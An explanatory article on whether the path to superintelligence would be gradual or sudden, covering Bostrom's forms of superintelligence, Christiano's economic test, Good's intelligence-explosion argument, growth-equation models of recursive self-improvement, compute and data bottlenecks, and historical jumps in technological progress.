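# Gradual and Sudden Paths to Superintelligence, and the Role of Augmented Human Groups

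## What gradual and sudden mean, and the routes to superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess engine does not qualify because it exceeds humans only at chess. Takeoff is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Researchers have argued for years over whether takeoff would be gradual or sudden, and whether groups of people made collectively smarter by networks, software or brain implants would be a stage on the way.

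People who agree that superintelligence is possible still disagree about how it would arrive and how quickly. Differing definitions explain only part of this disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models did the primary drafting under the researchers' direction. The review found that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, even when they hold the definitions fixed.

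Two such people can agree on everything about present AI systems and still disagree about whether a somewhat better system would just be somewhat more useful or would take over improving itself. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* takes a strong version of the first view. It argues that artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, would have no immediate impact on the world, and that no level of capability is a particularly significant threshold. The opposite view dates back to the 1960s and rests on a feedback loop.

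### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's definition leaves open what the extra ability consists of, and he distinguished three forms.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In the passage that *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes from his book, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

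A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present mind or organisation. Companies and academic fields are already collective intelligences, but not superintelligences. Ten million AI systems might form a collective superintelligence if each were as capable as a good scientist and could share its results with the others instantly.

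A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, regardless of how fast it thinks. Humans have a similar advantage over other animals. A troop of chimpanzees would not prove a theorem even if it had a thousand years or a million more members.

These forms are good at different things. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. A collective has to split its problem into pieces, and its members have to spend time and effort communicating, which is also why large organisations tend to think more slowly than their members. The post concludes that a comparable speed intelligence could do anything a collective one could,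 at least as well. Groups can bring together different knowledge and approaches, but the post discounts this advantage, arguing that a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another.

Readers of the post disagreed about a separate question, how much a group gains from extra members. PhilGoetz counted significant advances using four different lists and reported that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He attributed the fall to how science is organised, saying that it produces far more than scientists can read, recognise or pass on. A researcher on graphene, the one-atom-thick form of carbon, replied that the easy experiments get done first. The founding experiment needed a flake on a substrate and a few wires, but some years later a publishable result in the same area took a precisely aligned stack of graphene and boron nitride.

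PhilGoetz did not publish his data in the exchange, so his numbers deserve caution. The disagreement matters for linked groups of people because better networks could free up an enormous amount of thought if poor organisation is holding science back, but would help much less if the problems themselves are getting harder.

Bostrom added that any of these forms could in time build the others, so they can all indirectly do the same things even where their direct abilities differ. For example, a sufficiently good collective could design a quality superintelligence, though it could never become one itself.

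### Four questions that people run together

The question "Will takeoff be gradual?" can be about at least four things: when takeoff starts, how long it lasts, whether it contains jumps, and whether one project or the whole society goes through it.

Takeoff can start early and still be slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends this combination, and argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if advanced AI comes soon than if it comes late. The start of takeoff is hard to date. If no threshold has special significance, observers may disagree for years about whether it has begun.

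The length of the transition to superintelligence matters mostly because of what people can do while it is under way. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that change could come far faster than human institutions are designed to handle, leaving no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a usable definition of a jump, which it calls a discontinuity. It measures the jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. If a score had been rising by two points a year and one new system added twenty, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. The size depends on how one extends the old trend, and AI Impacts says it used judgment to do this.

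Transitions to superintelligence also differ in who goes through them. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread over the economy. This contrast combines how abrupt the change is with how widely it is shared, and the two can vary separately. A single laboratory could improve its systems smoothly in secret, and the rest of the world would experience the result as a jump. The economist Robin Hanson focuses on scope and doubts that any single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, however its progress looks from the inside.

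Continuity and speed are the easiest to tell apart, because progress can be continuous and still very fast. A system that gets 10 percent better on some measure every week shows no sudden jump, but after a year it is about 142 times better than when it started. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to its neighbours but the slope is too steep to ski safely. The comparison was prompted by a model from the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems to follow within another year.

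Many writers call a smooth takeoff a "slow takeoff", which is a bad name because a smooth takeoff could be the faster kind. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively argues that a smooth takeoff would take less calendar time on average than one with a late leap. A set of slides on Davidson's approach, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describes a mechanism that could cause this. AI that can automate more tasks has more economic impact, which attracts investment that pays for better AI. Weak but useful systems start this loop early, and without them it can't start before the final breakthrough.

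### Two yardsticks on one imagined path

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The classes leave a gap between days and months. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, proposed a test based on economic statistics instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The same pattern should hold at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even in Christiano's slow takeoff, world output would grow faster than at any time in recorded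 history.

Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied this test to estimates of past world output, most of them from a series that starts at one million BC. For each doubling, he checked whether an earlier one had taken no more than four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The period from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, probably counts too. Records from that far back are so sparse that these cases are weak evidence about anything except how rare such episodes have been.

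In one hypothetical case, AI systems match capable professionals at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence follows twenty months later. The systems improve a little every week, with no leap on any measure. This is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's durations, and it contains no discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, provided that the weekly gains continue an existing trend.

Christiano's test cannot yet be applied, because that description doesn't include how much AI was producing in the years before. A reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. The table sets human output at a constant 100 and adds a second case, in which AI output grows tenfold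 a year.

| Growth of AI output | Total output four years before the first one-year doubling | Total when that doubling begins | Total one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 101 (AI 1) | 200 (AI 100) | 400 (AI 300) |
| Tenfold a year | 100 (AI near 0) | 112.5 (AI 12.5) | 225 (AI 125) |

In the threefold case, output almost doubles over the four years beforehand, and ordinary growth in the human part completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test. In the tenfold case, output rises by an eighth in four years and then doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as fast. Both curves are smooth and compatible with the same twenty months from human level to superintelligence.

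The post concludes that AI could develop slowly as a technology and still fail the test if it has no major economic effect until it is nearly transformative. Davidson's slides distinguish capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI improves, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. Bostrom's durations measure capabilities takeoff, while Christiano's doublings measure impact takeoff. A takeoff could also have no effect on economic output if a machine became powerful enough to ignore the economy before its products reached the market.

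### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect something abrupt in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument fits in a paragraph of his paper, and its steps are these:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
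3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in turn, and their designs better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Hence his remark that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

The loop in the last two steps is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. This loop leads to an intelligence explosion only if each round of progress comes faster than the one before. Given his definition, Good's steps establish that the loop would occur, but not that it would accelerate. Progress could slow even as the loop continues, if each improvement makes the next one harder by more than the machines' added ability can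 offset. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how the effort applied compares with the difficulty of further gains, which researchers try to quantify with mathematical models of self-improvement.

The argument also starts with a machine already far beyond any human, so it leaves out the progress up to that point. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) distinguishes "sudden emergence" from "explosive aftermath" and objects to the habit of assuming they go together. General AI could emerge over decades and still have an explosive aftermath, or it could appear overnight and then improve slowly.

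Three years earlier, Good (1962) had suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby could probably be built at many times the cost, and a further small percentage increase would produce a baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In this picture, nearly all the distance lies below the human level, and the range from ordinary person to genius is a thin band near the top. A machine improving at a steady rate would cross that band very quickly, so its progress would look sudden to people, whose own intelligence lies within the band.

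One of Bostrom's other reasons to expect quick progress just past the human level was that a new machine might read the whole internet and become much more capable. Someone replying to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's post on his takeoff chapter, asked why a system would reach human level without having already read most of the internet as part of learning to read. The objection has held up well, since today's language models learn from enormous quantities of web text long before they can do a professional's job. Most of the gain from reading the internet therefore comes too early to cause a jump past the human level.

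### The routes

The definition of superintelligence doesn't require a machine, although Good wrote about machines. The routes differ in what they improve and in how hard it is to improve, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. The last column follows his judgments from 2014, mostly as *Superintelligence 6* summarises them.

| Route | What improves | How hard further gains are |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence alone | Algorithms, training material, computing hardware | Hard to judge for algorithms; possibly easy for hardware, since a project can buy more |
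| People amplified by tools, networks and organisations | How people find, share and divide up intellectual work | Hard for organisations; moderate for the internet, and harder as the easy gains run out |
| Brain interfaces | The connection between brains and computers, or between brains | About as hard as building human-level AI, if the aim is superintelligence |
| Biological enhancement | Individual brains, through diet, drugs or genetic selection | Diminishing returns for diet and drugs; genetic gains get easier at first, then harder |

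The biological route is the easiest to quantify. Bostrom estimated that using a genetic test to choose the better of two embryos could add about 4 IQ points, and choosing the best of a thousand about 24, once geneticists understand the genes well enough. But the children would still have to grow up, a delay that machines avoid. Bostrom also pointed out that machine components run some ten million times faster than neurons and are not limited to the space inside a skull. These advantages are the main reason most writing on takeoff concerns machines. The brain-interface route has also had enthusiasts, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, whose idea of "radiotelepathy" was a radio link between brains.

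The middle two rows of the table describe ways to build an augmented collective, a group of people who use networks, software, AI systems or brain interfaces to think better together. Such a group could play three different roles in the transition to superintelligence.

A human society organised well enough would itself be a collective superintelligence, even without a machine mind. Bostrom doubts this route because people already put vast effort into improving organisations, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. At 2 percent a year, productivity takes 35 years to double. Growth would have to speed up drastically for this route to lead to superintelligence before the others.

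Human augmentation could instead be a stage in which people working with machines outperform both unaided people and machines on their own, until the machines no longer gain anything from the partnership. A long stage would make takeoff more gradual and spread it across every firm and ministry that used the tools, but a stage of a few months would make little difference.

The group could instead be the workforce that builds machine superintelligence. In this role it doesn't need to be superintelligent, only to do AI research faster than it otherwise would, and its success may shorten the takeoff that follows. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example to calculate how weak the feedback is at first. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and employees spend half a percent of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05 percent of their working time and its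 next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, fed them and drove them to work, a 10 percent improvement in all these products might make employees nearly 10 percent more productive.

The share of the research that the tools affect is therefore what matters. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's own actions, rather than the work of others, become the main driver of its further improvement. Before crossover, the pace depends on how well people and tools work together. After it, people or any other slow part of the process may still limit the pace. The writer Kevin Kelly made this kind of objection to a fast takeoff, arguing that slower processes soon hold up faster thinking.

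## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

In Bostrom's model of takeoff, a system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. After crossover, when the system does most of this work itself, optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

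The relation between optimization power and recalcitrance is hard to dispute because it is so unspecific. Neither quantity has a unit, and the relation doesn't specify how recalcitrance changes as a system improves. People who expect takeoff to last a weekend can accept it, as can people who expect thirty years, because they can disagree about recalcitrance. Later researchers replaced both quantities with ones they could at least try to measure.

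### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of self-improving AI start from an equation for general technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI by tracking the efficiency of software, A. A doubles when a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computing power. On one simple measure, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when it was released, and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

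The growth rate of A depends on research effort, R, and on how far A has already risen. Apart from a constant that sets the unit of time:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.75, doubling the researchers raises the growth rate by 68 percent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 16 percent unless research effort rises to compensate.

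In most industries better technology does not quickly produce more researchers, so steady progress takes an ever-growing research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this from fields as different as agriculture and semiconductors. AI could be an exception, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, R rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes:

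growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, which leads to an intelligence explosion. If β is larger, the software keeps improving, but each round of improvement takes longer than the last.

Researchers often express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Progress holds a steady pace when extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, which happens when A doubles r times for each doubling of R. The forum post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives an equivalent definition in terms of cumulative research. If r is 1.2, a doubling of effort produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which supply 1.2 doublings of AI labour for the next round. If r is 0.7, each round supplies fewer doublings than the one before.

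The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise takes different values. He also points out that A in this model is the number of workers and leaves out how clever they are, so the equation describes a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research on becoming more intelligent.

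### Three cases from the same start

Suppose AI takes over the research and the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. The table shows how efficiency grows from there for three pairs of exponents. A curve diverges when the formula gives an infinite value.

| Exponents | Each doubling time, compared with the last | Gain after one year | Time to a thousandfold gain | Curve diverges after |
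|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75, β = 0.25 (r = 3) | 29% shorter | 68 times | 13 months | 14 months |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | 7% shorter | 9 times | 30 months | 60 months |
| λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 (r = 0.7) | 11% longer | 7 times | 67 months | never |

If r is exactly 1, software efficiency keeps doubling every four months, so it increases 8 times in a year and about a thousand times in 40 months.

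The r = 3 case resembles what Good had in mind. The r = 1.2 case is also an intelligence explosion, since every doubling comes faster than the last, but after a year its software is about nine times as efficient instead of eight, a difference that would be very hard to detect in practice. So an r above 1 does not by itself make takeoff sudden. Nor does r alone determine the pace, which depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the curve takes 117 months to diverge.

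The starting speed matters as well, because all the times in the table scale with the first doubling. Cunningham and colleagues take a threefold gain per year as the recent rate of algorithmic progress, or a doubling every 7.6 months. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a news feature on automated AI research, cites a study based on interviews with AI researchers that estimated a 2-fold to 20-fold jump in the pace of progress. A twofold jump would shorten the first doubling to 3.8 months, close to the one in the table. A twentyfold jump would shorten it to about 11 days. Even the r = 0.7 case, in which progress slows from the start, would then reach a thousandfold gain in roughly six months, which could look like an explosion to everyone outside the laboratory.

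### Limits and training time

No real system can follow the r = 3 curve to the end. The twentieth doubling would take about four hours and the fortieth 14 seconds. Ord isn't sure whether anyone working on these models believes capability would become infinite. The usual view is that the equation could describe much of the growth before it stops applying.

His own contribution concerns the generation time, his term for how long one pass through the feedback loop takes. Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test each successor before it can contribute. Each step adds a finite amount. If every step also takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so the curve cannot diverge by then, however large the steps become.

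Divergence requires generation times to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, so infinitely many would fit into that period. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Ord takes an early example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined digital researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third half a year, and the sequence ends after four years.

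In Ord's examples, the generation time is seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model, months for a better training process, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, and he expects them to stop producing gains if nothing else changes.

A minimum training time would prevent divergence in the r = 3 case. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least a month. The doubling time falls from four months to one over the first five doublings, which take about 11 months, and then stays at one month. Growth would be exponential from then on, but efficiency would still increase 4,096-fold each year. Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would follow this general pattern, accelerating as machines replace people, continuing at a fast but steady rate, and then flattening as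 it approaches some ceiling.

Estimates of the limit on software efficiency are mostly guesswork. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI fully automates AI research. They reasoned that training efficiency could improve by about four orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people do, then added estimates for gains beyond that. Six orders of magnitude is about 20 doublings. From the four-month start, these take under 14 months in the r = 3 case, about 45 months in the r = 1.2 case and about 21 years in the r = 0.7 case.

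The choice of measure can also create or remove apparent explosions. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so steady gains in rating points correspond to exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord gives another example, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, its time horizon would become infinite, yet it might still be worse than people at learning something new.

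### Estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and thought it about 60 percent likely that software progress would accelerate after the initial speed-up from automation. They started from past rates of software improvement, then adjusted for compute bottlenecks and for AI systems becoming smarter over time. In an earlier forecast, discussed in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Davidson gave a similar 65 percent chance of an explosion from software alone, but his median guess was that it would last only two or three orders of magnitude.

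Their range of r covers all three cases in the table. It is wide partly because of how researchers have to estimate r. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives an r of 1, exactly on the threshold.

They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. One study found that the methods used in the first, largest phase of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of the biggest models. Another estimated that efficiency grew tenfold a year when everything that goes into a model is included. If effort is still assumed to triple each year, these figures imply r of about 0.8 and 2.1. The growth rate of effort is also uncertain. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that the share of its research computing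 power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, effort has recently been growing faster than threefold a year, and r is lower than these calculations suggest.

The estimates also extrapolate from human researchers to AI systems. Millions of copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that running more agents in parallel mostly adds speed and that the gains on harder problems diminish very quickly.

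### How strong the loop is now

The three cases assume that AI already does all the research. To assess the loop before that point, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three factors:

1. the returns to research, r;
2. how much research effort rises when models become more capable;
3. how much more capable models become when software efficiency rises.

If the product exceeds 1, AI progress accelerates even with no growth in human labour or computing power. The model measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Doubling software efficiency adds an estimated 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, so each point must raise effort by roughly 15 percent.

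The observed figure is based on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later Anthropic survey, staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a more than ninefold gain.

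These figures give the loop a strength of about 0.56, and it would need a strength of 1 to sustain itself. Naam is more pessimistic, calculating in September 2026 that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, because improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step.

One input could explain much of the gap between the two results. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, their formula gives a loop strength of 0.14 to 0.28, so the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

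All these figures are averages over a period when AI was changing quickly, but acceleration depends on the effect of the next point on the index. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The recent gain would be 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold, even though the average over all 16 points would still be 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each point is increasing. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of them call the calibration very loose and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

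There is also reason to expect the effect to rise steeply near full automation. As *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* explains, when AI can do half the tasks in AI research, people can concentrate on the other half, which is loosely like doubling the staff. At 90 percent, it is like having ten times the staff. By the same arithmetic, going from 90 to 99 percent would multiply the effective staff by ten again. The feedback loop could therefore be weak today and become strong once only a few human tasks remain, although those tasks may be the hardest to automate.

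The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at research spending and found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They concluded from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This lowers the odds of an explosion, but the growth equation already allows for it. Ideas get harder to find in all three worked cases (β is above zero), and two of them still accelerate. The result is decisive only if ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour can compensate.

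The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the labour to have the larger effect. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. He argues that in both fields AI can check many of its results and practise on thousands of examples, and that much of the progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas. An automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work each week. METR's guess that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic is also evidence against Naam's view. Naam cites, among other evidence, how often AI still needs help with real research tasks.

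Patel's comparison is weakest where researchers have to wait for experimental results. A mathematician can often check a proof without running an experiment, but someone with an idea for training a better model usually has to train one to find out whether the idea works.

### Researchers, computing power and experiments

AI research uses both thinking and computing power. If one cannot replace the other, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would soon be held back by a shortage of chips, and self-improvement would stall. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this objection to an intelligence explosion depends on thinking and computing power being complements, the economic term for inputs that mostly work together. Researchers might be able to replace some computing power by designing experiments more carefully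 and choosing better ones to run.

Suppose a laboratory multiplies its AI researchers while its computing power stays fixed at 1. Its effective research effort is some kind of average of the two inputs, and which kind depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists can represent three degrees of replaceability with the harmonic mean, the geometric mean, and the square of the average of the square roots.

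| Researchers multiplied by | Effort if computing power is hard to replace (harmonic mean) | Effort in the intermediate case (geometric mean) | Effort if it is easy to replace (square-root average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

In the first column, ten thousand times as many researchers cannot do more than double the research effort. Effort then stops rising with A, and progress slows down whatever the value of r was. In the geometric case, effort grows only as the square root of A, which halves the effective r. The worked case with r = 3 would fall to 1.5 and still accelerate, while the one with r = 1.2 would fall to 0.6 and slow down. (Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes an adjustment for this problem, so halving it again would count the bottleneck twice.)

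Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to try to find out which column is closest to reality. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Past data are a poor guide because both inputs grew together. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so nobody has seen what happens when the number of researchers grows very rapidly and the number of chips stays fixed.

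*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Whitfill, argues for direct experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

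Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a product. Better judgement would free a lot of computing power if it could eliminate half the experiments, but it will save much less if researchers need most of them to find out what works at all.

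Better judgement about which experiments to run helps more when fewer of the possible experiments are productive. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that search for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. Luuk defined an agent's intelligence as the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random, and set this at 10 percent for an ordinary agent and 90 percent for a superintelligent one. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the ordinary agent picks a productive one about 11 percent of the time and the superintelligent one 90 percent of the time, an advantage of about 8 to 1. If half are productive, the figures are 55 and 95 percent, and the advantage falls to 1.7 to 1.

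The simulations followed the same pattern. The superintelligent agent finished 8.9 times as fast in a slow physical setting with many useless hypotheses, but only 1.8 times as fast in a setting where the agents already had most of the knowledge and few hypotheses were useless, which made the remaining tasks easy. Progress could also be very slow in the settings where intelligence helped most. Even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where each test took a hundredth as long.

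Luuk's maximum advantage of 9 to 1 is an assumption about how much smarter one agent is than the other, since it follows from the chosen probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. Every test also takes the same time whichever agent chooses it, and the agents can't invent quicker tests or run tests in parallel. These assumptions fit slow physical experiments better than software research, and Luuk accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital work. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how quickly a superintelligence could develop new physical technologies than about how quickly AI could improve its own code.

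Computing power may also limit how much better algorithms help. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in AI algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. With training compute at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips. But researchers might have found algorithms that suit large runs simply because they were planning larger runs, and might find other kinds if the supply of chips stopped growing.

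More chips are the obvious way out of this bottleneck, and the investment loop in Davidson's slides could help pay for them. That loop can cause acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so, but its speed is limited by the pace of construction and finance. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition alone led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

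### Data and uneven progress

Some of the knowledge a better model needs may not exist in a form computers can learn from. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues that this would slow even the automation of AI research. Choosing promising projects, coordinating dozens of teams and running huge computing clusters all depend on experience that people rarely write down. He imagines every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt probably wouldn't work, and researchers would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to lengthen takeoff by several years.

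Peter McIntyre, whose company builds simulated training tasks for AI companies, describes a similar shortage today. Building tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions requires experts in such attacks, and the number available to hire is limited.

Davidson replies that human learning proves much greater efficiency is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars need vastly more practice. He expects automated researchers to find a learning method that works across many fields, mostly by training in digital environments. A small amount of human data would then be enough to check that the method carries over. He also expects companies to pay for whatever data they lack.

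The example of the teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long it would take to discover a method for machines. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be especially good at finding new paradigms. His argument also has a weakness, because the data shortage should be less severe in AI research than in fields such as law or factory work. AI companies employ the experts whose work they want to automate, and computers can check a lot of that work automatically.

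This makes uneven progress likely. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, but even that acceleration could be brief. Suppose two procedures each account for half of a model's computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that procedure's computation to zero would double overall efficiency, but there would be no further gains until the other procedure improved. An acceleration confined to software and mathematics could look sudden inside an AI company while economic output, the measure used in Christiano's test, barely changed.

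## Precedents from technology, evolution and economic growth

Nobody has measured the growth equation's exponents well enough to tell whether it predicts a gradual or a sudden takeoff. Another approach is to ask how often progress has jumped in the past. The record includes inventions, the evolution of the human brain and the few occasions when the whole world economy began to grow faster. Both sides of the takeoff debate cite this record, often using the same events.

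### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is a systematic search for jumps in technological progress. The researchers collected candidate inventions, chose measures for each, such as the pounds of cotton a person could gin in a day, and looked for historical data. They expressed the size of each jump in years of progress on the earlier trend, which they usually extended as a straight line or an exponential.

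*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends for sudden jumps in progress. It counts a jump as large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and as robust if it seemed clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Of the 38 trends, 15 contained a large jump, and 12 (32 percent) contained one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps, and the paper describes each of them.

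Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. Explosive power had doubled twice in the previous thousand years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts, using the full data, estimated that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress. But nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion of a given size, so there may have been no jump in explosive power per dollar.

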